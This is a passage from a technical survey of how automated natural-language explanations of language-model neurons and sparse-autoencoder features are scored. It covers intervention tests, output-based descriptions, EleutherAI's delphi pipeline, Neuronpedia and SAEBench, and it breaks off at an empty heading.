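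*FADE* shares a weakness with the older score. Its rated sample normally consists of 50 strongly activating sentences and 450 with lower activation, so it will contain few near misses, such as sentences about ordinary belts. A language model also does both the writing and the rating. GPT-4o mini, the default, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the sentences without the concept and 79% of those that clearly had it.

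Clarity may also be low when the explanation is right but the feature is unreliable, firing on some instances of its concept but not others. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using an explanation. They gave 15 texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini, had it write ten similar texts, and measured the share of new texts that activated the feature. This share, called the feature's sensitivity, is roughly the precision that a perfect explanation would get.

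Of 1,347 Gemma Scope features whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. People compared 62 of the new texts that had not activated the feature with the originals, without knowing which kind they were looking at, and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. A feature may still depend on something that people don't notice. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude most of the features in this SAE because they were too rare or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

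Unreliable features thus account for some of the failures, but only about 6% of these well-scored features failed to activate on half or more of the new texts. When the team added automatically written descriptions to the prompt along with the examples, the new texts activated the features less often. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions sometimes being too general.

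## Testing explanations by intervening on the network

A neuron can fire on exactly the words its explanation describes and still have no effect on the model's output. Later layers may not use its activation, or they may get the same information from other neurons. Researchers therefore distinguish the information a unit encodes from the information the model uses. Precision and recall measure only what a unit encodes. Testing what the model uses requires changing the unit's activation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

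*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes a test of this kind. Its main practical concern is model editing. Someone who wants to correct a model's answers about places might alter the neurons labelled "locations", but this would have no effect if the model doesn't use those neurons.

### Swapping a value between two prompts

Huang and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "The year after Y is". Suppose a neuron has the explanation "years", and the model correctly continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The test has three steps:

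1. Run the model on the 2000 prompt, called the source, and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on the 2023 prompt, called the base, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value. Leave the rest of the computation alone.
3. Read off the next token.

If the model takes the year from this neuron, it should now output 2001, even though the prompt contains 2023. If it still outputs 2024, it got the year from somewhere else. Any other output also counts as a failure.

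This procedure is an interchange intervention. Let $M(s)$ be the model's run on source $s$, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ its run on base $b$ with neuron $a$ set to the value $z$, and $\tau$ the answer read from a run. The explanation passes on a pair of prompts if

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big), \qquad \text{where } z \text{ is the value of } a \text{ in } M(s)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which this holds. Huang and colleagues used 256 pairs per task. For neurons in the first 24 layers, they made the swap at the tokens that express the concept, such as the year. For later layers, they made it at the last token of the prompt, because earlier research suggests that the model has moved the relevant information there by then.

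They also swapped neurons in groups, because these layers usually spread a concept over many neurons. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations connected them to it and swapped the top K percent together. K ranged from 1 to 100, and one percent of a GPT-2 XL layer is 64 neurons.

Two other rankings served as baselines. One was random. The other, token-activation correlation, did not use the explanations. It ranked neurons higher the more active they were on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and the less active they were on the other tokens.

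### The tasks

The year prompt is only an illustration. The experiments covered six concepts, with two tasks for each. These concepts account for about 80,000, or 27%, of OpenAI's explanations.

| Concept | Share of all explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting miles to kilometres; comparing two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Putting a verb in the past tense; telling transitive from intransitive verbs |
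| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; naming a person's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing a verb's tense; naming the next day |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | Matching a verb to its subject; matching a pronoun to its noun |

In the capital task, for example, the base might be "The capital of Canada is" and the source "The capital of Japan is". After a successful swap, the model answers "Tokyo". The team filled each template with at least 30 different strings and checked that GPT-2 XL completed them all correctly, so that a wrong answer after a swap couldn't be due to the model lacking the relevant fact.

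### GPT-4's choices did little better than chance

On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they had a larger effect. Neurons chosen by token-activation correlation had a much larger effect than either group on every task. Huang and colleagues conclude that anyone using the explanations to decide which weights to edit would do about as well picking neurons at random.

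The comparison is weaker for the rarer concepts. If the explanations for each concept were spread evenly over the layers, each layer would have about six neurons with explanations about plural endings and about 19 with explanations about time expressions. The smallest group in the experiment has 64 neurons, so most of its neurons would have explanations that don't mention the concept. A result close to random is then almost inevitable. This can't explain the results for verbs and locations, which would have about 576 and 256 neurons per layer.

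Swapping more neurons always strengthened the effect, and swapping all the neurons in the tested layers changed the output on every task. The effect was strongest in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons with the highest token-activation correlation produced 80% of it. In the middle and later layers, the team saw an effect only when they swapped neurons in several consecutive layers together.

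Even 20% of a layer is 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

### Is the neuron or the sentence at fault?

If no single neuron controls the answer, even a perfect description of one would fail this test, and the fault would lie in choosing to explain single neurons. Huang and colleagues largely accept this and argue that researchers should look at groups of neurons instead. OpenAI had also conceded that its explanations leave out a neuron's effects. Reading "years" to mean that the model gets the year from this neuron therefore goes beyond what OpenAI asked GPT-4 to describe.

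Redundancy can also hide the real role of a neuron or feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses SAE features to study the assistant persona of chat models, makes this point about ablation (setting a feature to zero). Several features may share a piece of information, and the model may also read it from more than one token, so removing one copy leaves others in place. The same could happen when someone swaps 64 neurons and leaves the other 6,336 unchanged.

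But all of these difficulties also apply to the token-activation ranking, which does much better at selecting groups of neurons of the same size for the same swaps. Groups with a large effect therefore exist, and GPT-4's explanations are bad at finding them. The explanations are partly responsible for the poor result with groups, though not for the failure of single neurons.

The ranking has an unfair advantage because it uses activations on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from five excerpts of unrelated text. A fairer comparison would have chosen the ranked neurons using different prompts. However, anyone editing the model for a particular task can measure activations on that task, so the comparison is still a reasonable guide to what they should do.

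Huang and colleagues point out that success with the swap on one task is strong evidence for an explanation, but however many tasks the swap fails on, it might still work on another. They tried two tasks per concept.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

One might expect SAE features to do better, since each is supposed to stand for one thing. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual explanations of features predict the features' effects on the model's output. They also tried writing explanations from those effects. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but raising its activation makes the model produce more words related to war. Together, these facts show that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial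 settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

Their first method, VocabProj, needs no text. The last step of a language model multiplies its internal numbers by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. VocabProj applies this step directly to the feature's direction $v_f$:

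$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the unembedding values are (1, 0) for "peace" and (0, 1) for "war". Without the rescaling, each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the logit of "peace" and 0.8 to that of "war". GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description.

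The second method, TokenChange, measures the feature's effect while the model runs. The team fixed the feature at a high activation while the model ran on 32 random prompts, averaged the change in each token's logit, and gave GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Unlike VocabProj, this method accounts for how later layers change the feature's contribution.

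Both methods were compared with ordinary explanations based on activating texts. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is easy to pass because any difference in the right direction is enough, but a description of a rare feature still fails if none of the sentences activates it.

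The output test used steering, which means holding a feature's activation at a chosen high value while the model writes. The team steered the model on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths each, which produced 12 short texts per feature. They did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the first feature's description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

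The team sampled 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1. Some of the Gemma 2 features came from its residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. For these features, the judge matched 49.2% of the ordinary explanations with the right texts, 54.9% of the TokenChange descriptions and 56.5% of the VocabProj descriptions. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

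Lucky guesses inflate these percentages. If each description either makes the answer clear or leaves the judge to guess, 49.2% means that about 24% of ordinary explanations identify the feature's effect, and 56.5% means that about 35% of the other kind do.

The order reversed on the input test. For the Llama neurons, ordinary explanations passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Transluce's explanations, which were selected for high simulation scores, a measure of how well they predict activations, passed 89.8% of the time but still did worse than the output-based descriptions on the output test.

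TokenChange has a built-in advantage in the output test, since both rely on forcing the feature to a high value. VocabProj did just as well without forcing the value, so this advantage can't explain the whole result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy, and their methods depend on the wording of the prompts. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text may also have no natural description as a list of words.

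Steering is also a rather artificial test. *Many Are My Names* prefers it to ablation but notes that it puts the model into states it doesn't normally reach, and that its strength is set by convention. A description that predicts the effect of strong steering may therefore be wrong about what the feature does at ordinary activations. In an interchange intervention, each swapped value at least comes from a real run of the model.

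### Scoring an intervention

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Gonçalo Paulo and three co-authors, reports a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. An explainer working from those texts would have to infer when the model is about to mention reputation, while one working from the output only has to notice the repeated theme.

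The paper's intervention score measures how much easier an explanation is to guess from text written under the intervention. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a passage followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and computes the probability of the explanation $z$ as the missing words. The score compares passages written with the intervention and without it:

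$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

If the explanation is "numbers" and its probability rises from 0.5% to 2%, that pair of passages contributes log 4, or about 1.39. The score is zero on average if the intervention makes the explanation no easier to guess.

A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word forever, which would be very easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each feature so that the intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each feature, they gave the explainer 10 prompts along with the tokens whose probability rose most, and used 30 other prompts for scoring. The model added up to eight tokens to each prompt.

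In layer 32, features of the trained SAE had higher intervention scores than features of an untrained one, and they scored higher with their own explanations than with explanations shuffled among them. The intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, which tests whether a scorer can use an explanation to judge if the right tokens are marked in a text. Many features with low fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe.

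The two negatively correlated scores belong to different explanations of the same feature, one written from activating texts and the other from the intervention, so the correlation does not show that good input explanations predict effects badly. There was also little correlation elsewhere in the network, including in early layers, where nearly all the intervention scores were low, and in layer 41. Gur-Arieh's output test is better evidence of whether input explanations predict effects, because its judge receives the ordinary explanation itself.

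### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The methods so far look for a feature's meaning in the text that activates it or the text it produces. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) question whether every feature has such a meaning. They work from the weights of the SAE and the model, without texts or an explainer.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the model's activations. Liu and Deng compare the encoder direction with the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, to see which input tokens the feature responds to. They compare the decoder direction with the unembedding, as VocabProj does, to see which output tokens the feature promotes.

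In this study, a feature counts as "semantic" if its top ten tokens are spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "your", "yours" and their equivalents in several other languages. On the output side, an average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions.

Those percentages depend heavily on where Liu and Deng set the thresholds. They set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features fail each condition by construction. If the conditions were independent, 12.5% of the layer would pass all three. The figure of about a quarter therefore doesn't estimate how many features have a meaning. A feature with a clear meaning, such as sarcasm, might also not favour any set of similar tokens. The pattern across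 layers is more robust and hardly changes when the output-side thresholds move.

Liu and Deng then checked the predicted effects by ablation. They took 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and set each to zero on the text that activates it most. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature active at the same position with a decoder direction of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect on its top token's logit in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features.

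Some of this follows from the arithmetic, because subtracting a direction that raises a token's logit will lower that logit unless later layers compensate. The experiment shows that they generally don't, but it uses the text that activates each feature most strongly, where removing the feature should have the largest effect.

Other features affect attention, the mechanism by which the model brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each token's query determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and its key determines how strongly later tokens attend to it. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should either focus a token's attention on a few tokens or make later tokens attend strongly to it. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For the second kind,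 the median was 9 to 37 times as much.

An English explanation could be entirely accurate about the texts that activate such a feature and still leave out its effect on attention. VocabProj would miss that effect too. Liu and Deng didn't score any English explanations, so they didn't measure how often published labels leave out such effects.

### Do the two kinds of explanation agree?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the ordinary and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the VocabProj description named a more general concept than the activating texts suggested. For another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, as with the war feature. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

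The sample contained only descriptions that had passed both the input and the output test. Such descriptions must fit, at least roughly, both what activates the feature and how it affects the output, so this selection probably made similar descriptions more common. Among all features, the share with similar descriptions may well be lower than 41%.

Agreement is also likely to depend on the model and the layer. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and Liu and Deng found much the same pattern on the input and output sides, with more semantic features in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, the share of semantic features on the output side rose from close to zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. On the input side, the share started very high and was negligible after the first third of the network. There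 will therefore often be little evidence for describing an early Llama feature by its outputs, or a late one by matching it to input tokens.

Output descriptions can also help find texts that activate features with no known activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia had listed as dead and wrote prompts from their output descriptions and top tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the SAEs for the layers that contain the neurons. In most of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

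For features that do activate, the best explanations combined evidence from activating texts and output tokens. The team either showed the explainer both kinds of evidence together or joined the separate descriptions. For Gemma 2, the best combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on each test. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence generally worked better for predicting activations, while joining the finished descriptions worked better for predicting effects.

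## Open pipelines built outside the large laboratories

Much of the evidence on SAE features, including some of the results from Puri and colleagues and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, relies on publicly downloadable material. OpenAI's 2023 releases covered only GPT-2 models, so people who wanted to explain units in newer models or check others' explanations needed their own tools. Neuronpedia, which publishes explanations, and a software library from EleutherAI, which writes and scores them, supplied most of these tools.

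### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom, both later at the research organisation Decode Research, released Neuronpedia in 2023. Each unit has a page showing texts that activate it, with the activation on every token. The page also lists one or more explanations of the unit, with the name of the model and prompt that produced each. Visitors can compare an explanation with the texts, or type in a new sentence and see whether the unit activates on it.

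If someone has scored an explanation, the page also shows the score, and the site stores the scoring run, including the test texts and the scorer's answers. A score of 0.8 could mean that the scorer missed some activating texts or that it accepted some texts it should have rejected. A reader can use the stored run to find out which, or to apply a different scoring formula to the same answers.

EleutherAI planned from the start to put its results on the site so that others could check them for mistakes. Together with Neuronpedia, it later released explanations for several sets of features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

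### How EleutherAI's pipeline writes an explanation

EleutherAI described the first version of its pipeline in July 2024. Caden Juang wrote most of the code. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, gives a fuller account. The library is now called delphi, after the Greek temple with the inscription "Know Thyself".

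The pipeline first runs the subject model and its SAE over a large body of text and saves every non-zero activation with its token and position. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, in chunks of 256 tokens. This was too little text for many features in a 131,000-feature Gemma 2 9B SAE. On average, 30% of the features in each layer fired 200 times or fewer, including 15% that never fired. Only 5% never fired when the chunks were 1,024 tokens long, as in the SAE's training, and only 1% when the text came from the Pile, a collection closer to the training data. Features that never fire get no explanation, so an average score covers only the features that the chosen text activated.

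Next, the pipeline picks the examples that the explainer will see, which in the standard setting are 40 texts of 32 tokens each. OpenAI had used only the five strongest excerpts. Delphi can take the strongest examples, draw at random from all the activating texts, or sort those texts by activation into ten equal groups (deciles) and take the same number from each.

The explainer, by default Llama 3.1 70B, then reads the examples and writes a description. OpenAI's prompt listed one token per line with its activation. Delphi shows the text whole, puts double angle brackets around the activating tokens, and gives their activations afterwards. The instructions are to keep the description concise and not to list alternative interpretations. Prompting the explainer to reason step by step before answering took much longer and did not improve the scores. Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to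 do badly on features that depend on a longer stretch of text, because each example is so short.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation predicts how strongly a unit fires on each token. Paulo and colleagues argue that whether an SAE feature fires at all matters more than how strongly it fires, since a feature is at zero on nearly every token. They treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate activating texts from non-activating ones.

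In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and five short texts, and labels each text 1 if it predicts that the feature fires anywhere in it and 0 if not. The prompt includes a worked example with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The example assigns 1 to a text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and to one about a team's tackles and guards, and 0 to texts about the names of months, online advertising and a defensive end.

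A defensive end is also a football position. A scorer that took the explanation literally would answer 1 for that text and get four of the five right. The detection score is usually the balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of text:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{non-activating texts rejected}}{\text{all non-activating texts}}\right)$$

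In this example, the balanced accuracy would be ½ × (2/2 + 2/3), or 0.83. The averaging matters when the two groups differ in size. In 2024, EleutherAI tested each feature on 50 activating texts, five from each decile, and 20 random non-activating ones. A scorer that always answered 1 would have been right on 71% of these texts, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5. The 2025 experiments used 100 texts of each kind.

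Fuzzing tests whether an explanation picks out the right tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. One item for the same football feature reads "Media Day 2015 LSU **defensive** end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks **to the**", with bold replacing the original angle brackets. The correct answer is 0 because "to the" has nothing to do with football. Another item marks "running backs" and the "end" in "Defensive end", and the correct answer is 1.

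The two prompts are therefore inconsistent about whether a defensive end fits the explanation. The detection prompt also includes an instruction to return 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", although detection examples have no marked tokens. Neither error is likely to change the scores much, but readers can see them only because EleutherAI published its prompts.

To build the fuzzing items in 2024, EleutherAI took seven activating texts from each decile and marked the correct tokens in five and random non-activating tokens in two. All 70 texts activate the feature, so recognising the topic isn't enough to tell correct markings from random ones. Later critics found flaws in items of this kind, including some stored on Neuronpedia.

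### Surprisal and embedding scores

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask the scorer a question. It measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text. For a text $x$ and an explanation $z$, the information value is

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". If the explanation is about banking, a passage about bank branches should become more probable and one about gardening should not.

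The score, which statisticians call the AUROC, is the share of pairs in which the activating text has a higher value than the non-activating text. For example, if two activating texts have the values 3 and 1, and two non-activating texts have 2 and 0, the activating text has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists replaces $V(x)$. A model with 7 billion parameters did not do significantly better. For all four scores, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Delphi also scores the effects of interventions, using a separate method that Paulo and colleagues developed for output features.

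### "Stop" after "don't"

EleutherAI adapted OpenAI's "don't stop" example to show the errors that scoring should detect. In its version, a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad and loses precision, because it also covers "bus stop". An explanation can also be too narrow and lose recall, as "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" does by missing every "won't stop".

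Detection scores these two mistakes very differently. Suppose half of the activating texts contain "don't stop" and half "won't stop", and the scorer applies each explanation perfectly. With the narrow explanation, it rejects half of the activating texts, so the balanced accuracy is 0.75. With the broad one, it accepts all of them and wrongly accepts only the non-activating texts that contain "stop". If one random text in a thousand does, the expected balanced accuracy is 0.9995, almost the same as the correct explanation's score of 1. If all the non-activating texts contained phrases like "bus stop", the broad explanation's balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

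Fuzzing doesn't solve the problem, because a randomly chosen wrong token will rarely be another "stop". EleutherAI acknowledged that its methods share simulation's bias towards recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It tried taking counterexamples from features with similar directions, but put the results in an appendix because similar features can fire on the same text.

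Delphi now has a better source of counterexamples. According to its documentation, the library can search for non-activating texts similar in meaning to the activating ones, and can also show some of them to the explainer. Users have to turn this on, so delphi scores don't normally include it. A search by meaning may also miss "bus stop" as a counterexample to "don't stop", because the two phrases share a word but little meaning.

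### Cost and agreement

Low cost was the main attraction of the new scores. Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
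| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring would cost about $50. The cheaper form of simulation needs the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which the companies with the best closed models don't provide. Paulo and colleagues think it fairer to compare detection by Llama with simulation by Claude, because Claude is noticeably better at simulation. Detection is then about 54 times cheaper.

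Writing explanations costs far less than checking them. Paulo and colleagues estimated that a million explanations would cost $200 and detection scores for the same features almost $6,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which reused their pipeline, reports spending $5 on explaining 540 features of a small Llama model and $45 on scoring them. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could process 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for the earlier methods.

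The scores that take less compute than simulation can only partly replace it. Across 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. Detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, as expected of tests that use the same scorer and explanation but measure different things.

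An explanation can score well by one method and poorly by another. For example, an explanation about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Such verbs occur in almost any text, so the explanation helps the scorer identify the right tokens but not the right texts. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily tell a marked address from other marked text, but couldn't predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

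Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted their texts. Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. With 81 features, these differences are too small to show which of the three methods is best, but surprisal and embedding were clearly lower, at 0.34 and 0.32.

A high fuzzing score still needs careful interpretation. In 2024, EleutherAI examined individual answers and found that the scorer "utterly fails" on wrongly marked texts and did well mostly on correctly marked ones. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. In that case, the score would depend more on how readily the scorer accepts marked tokens than on whether the explanation excludes the wrong ones.

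### What the examples do to the explanation

Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 features to compare ways of choosing examples. These are the median scores:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each activation level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

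Explanations based on the strongest examples were more specific. They were better at excluding non-activating texts but missed more of the texts that activated the feature weakly. For one feature, the explanation based on the strongest examples described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The explanation based on a wider sample also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 and 0.93. The feature probably responds more to the letters than to the idea of a buffer.

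A wider sample can also hide the pattern. For another feature, an explanation based on the strongest examples described food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both tests. An explanation based on random examples vaguely described tokens near prepositions and articles and scored 0.57 and 0.54.

Explanations written from a wide sample of activation levels score slightly better on average, but the test favours them. The scoring texts came in equal numbers from all activation levels, so an explainer that had seen the same mixture was better prepared, as EleutherAI noted about its own 2024 results. OpenAI's test had the opposite bias because it drew half of its excerpts from the strongest activations. Neither result shows which explanation is better for someone who mainly cares about strong activations.

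### Larger explainers, and features against neurons

Larger explainers scored higher, but only up to a point. Median fuzzing scores were 0.70 for explanations by Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person who explained 100 features also scored 0.75. All three models were general-purpose, unlike the explainer that Transluce trained for this task. The person did better than the models on simulation, scoring 0.36 against Claude's 0.30, so explanations may still have room to improve in ways that fuzzing doesn't measure.

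Using Llama 8B instead of Llama 70B to score explanations lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70, the same drop as when Llama 8B wrote the explanations. Scores from different scorers are therefore not comparable, even for the same explanations.

The difference between features and neurons was much larger. A neuron's activation is hardly ever exactly zero, so Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token only when it was among the 32 most active.

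| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Features with random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations of the Llama neurons score barely above random explanations. The cut-off may be partly responsible, because it makes whether a neuron counts as active depend on the activity of the other neurons. However, allowing the top 256 neurons instead of the top 32 lowered the scores slightly, so a looser cut-off would not obviously have helped.

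The result for SAE size conflicts with that of Puri and colleagues, who found with *FADE* that the larger of two SAEs did worse. This may be partly because *FADE* also uses texts written from the explanation. An explanation that is too broad loses points on these texts but rarely on random ones. Random counterexamples probably become easier to reject as the SAE grows and its features become rarer, whether or not the explanations improve.

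### SAEBench

Researchers who design SAEs want a single score for a whole SAE so they can tell whether a new design is better than the last. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turns detection into such a score. This score is one of eight in the suite, and the team advises against combining them. Karvonen and Rager were independent researchers, and one of their co-authors worked at Anthropic.

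The benchmark samples 1,000 features that are not dead from an SAE. GPT-4o mini explains each feature from marked examples, some with the strongest activations and the rest sampled with probability proportional to their activation. It then gets the explanation and 14 new texts in random order, and predicts which texts will activate the feature. Two of the texts are those that activate the feature most, two are sampled in proportion to activation, and ten are drawn at random. A feature's score is the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score is the average over the 1,000 features. The evaluation takes about nine minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card.

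This score is plain accuracy, so its baseline isn't 0.5. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. A typical score of 0.84 means about 11.7 correct answers, only 1.7 more than that.

The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open models. Scores generally rose with the number of features, as they had in EleutherAI's tests, and features of the Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above neurons. In a comparison on Pythia-1B, another small open model, SAEs trained on the finished model scored only slightly higher than SAEs trained on a copy with random weights. The copy had learned nothing about language, but an SAE can still find features in it that respond to particular tokens, and those are easy to describe. A high score therefore shows that the features are easy to label, but they may not reflect anything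 the model has learned.

The score is also too coarse for the comparisons that designers usually make, although it is fairly stable across random seeds. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the suite, which he had helped to write. He ran the automated-interpretability score five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different seeds and got a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. He calculated that two SAEs, each scored once, must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

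But chance in training also makes a new SAE differ from the last one. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and split the variation in the scores by cause. For the automated-interpretability score, he could not distinguish the effect of the variant from chance. Reconstruction error, which compares the SAE's output with the original activations and needs no explanations, did separate the variants. Chanin could not use his artificial SAEs, whose correct features are known, to check the automated-interpretability score because their features have no meaning in natural language.

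### What outsiders can inspect

All of this work depends on models that companies have released. EleutherAI and the SAEBench team could explain features in Gemma and Llama because Google and Meta had published the weights. What else an outsider can get varies:

| Project | Weights | Activations | Prompts | Answers on single test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Covers open models and SAEs | On the unit's page, for selected texts | Named beside each explanation | In the stored scoring runs |
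| Delphi | Open subject models and SAEs; open explainer by default | The user computes and saves them | In the code and the paper | The user gets them by running a scorer |
| SAEBench | More than 200 SAEs, plus Gemma Scope | The code recomputes them | In the code | The user has to rerun the judge |

A critic who has the weights can test a feature on any new text, as Tian and colleagues did. The code and the SAEs let Chanin repeat a benchmark under conditions its creators had not tried. Anyone can also rescore the stored answers, which takes less compute because it doesn't require running a model.

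Exact results are harder to reproduce. EleutherAI keeps the scripts for its paper in a separate branch of the code because delphi has changed since the paper. SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini, a closed model, as its judge, so reproducing its scores depends on OpenAI continuing to offer the same version.

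## Experiments in writing better explanations

A better explainer should be able to raise OpenAI's average score of 0.15 if GPT-4 overlooked good descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but it won't help much if most neurons can't be described in a short sentence. Several groups have tried to find out which is true by changing the explainer and keeping the task the same. If the score rises on the same units with the same scorer, the old explainer must have missed something, but if it doesn't rise, the reason could be the unit or the scorer. Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue more generally, in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, that explanation-based scores make it hard to separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the models write and score its explanation.

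### Simpler prompts

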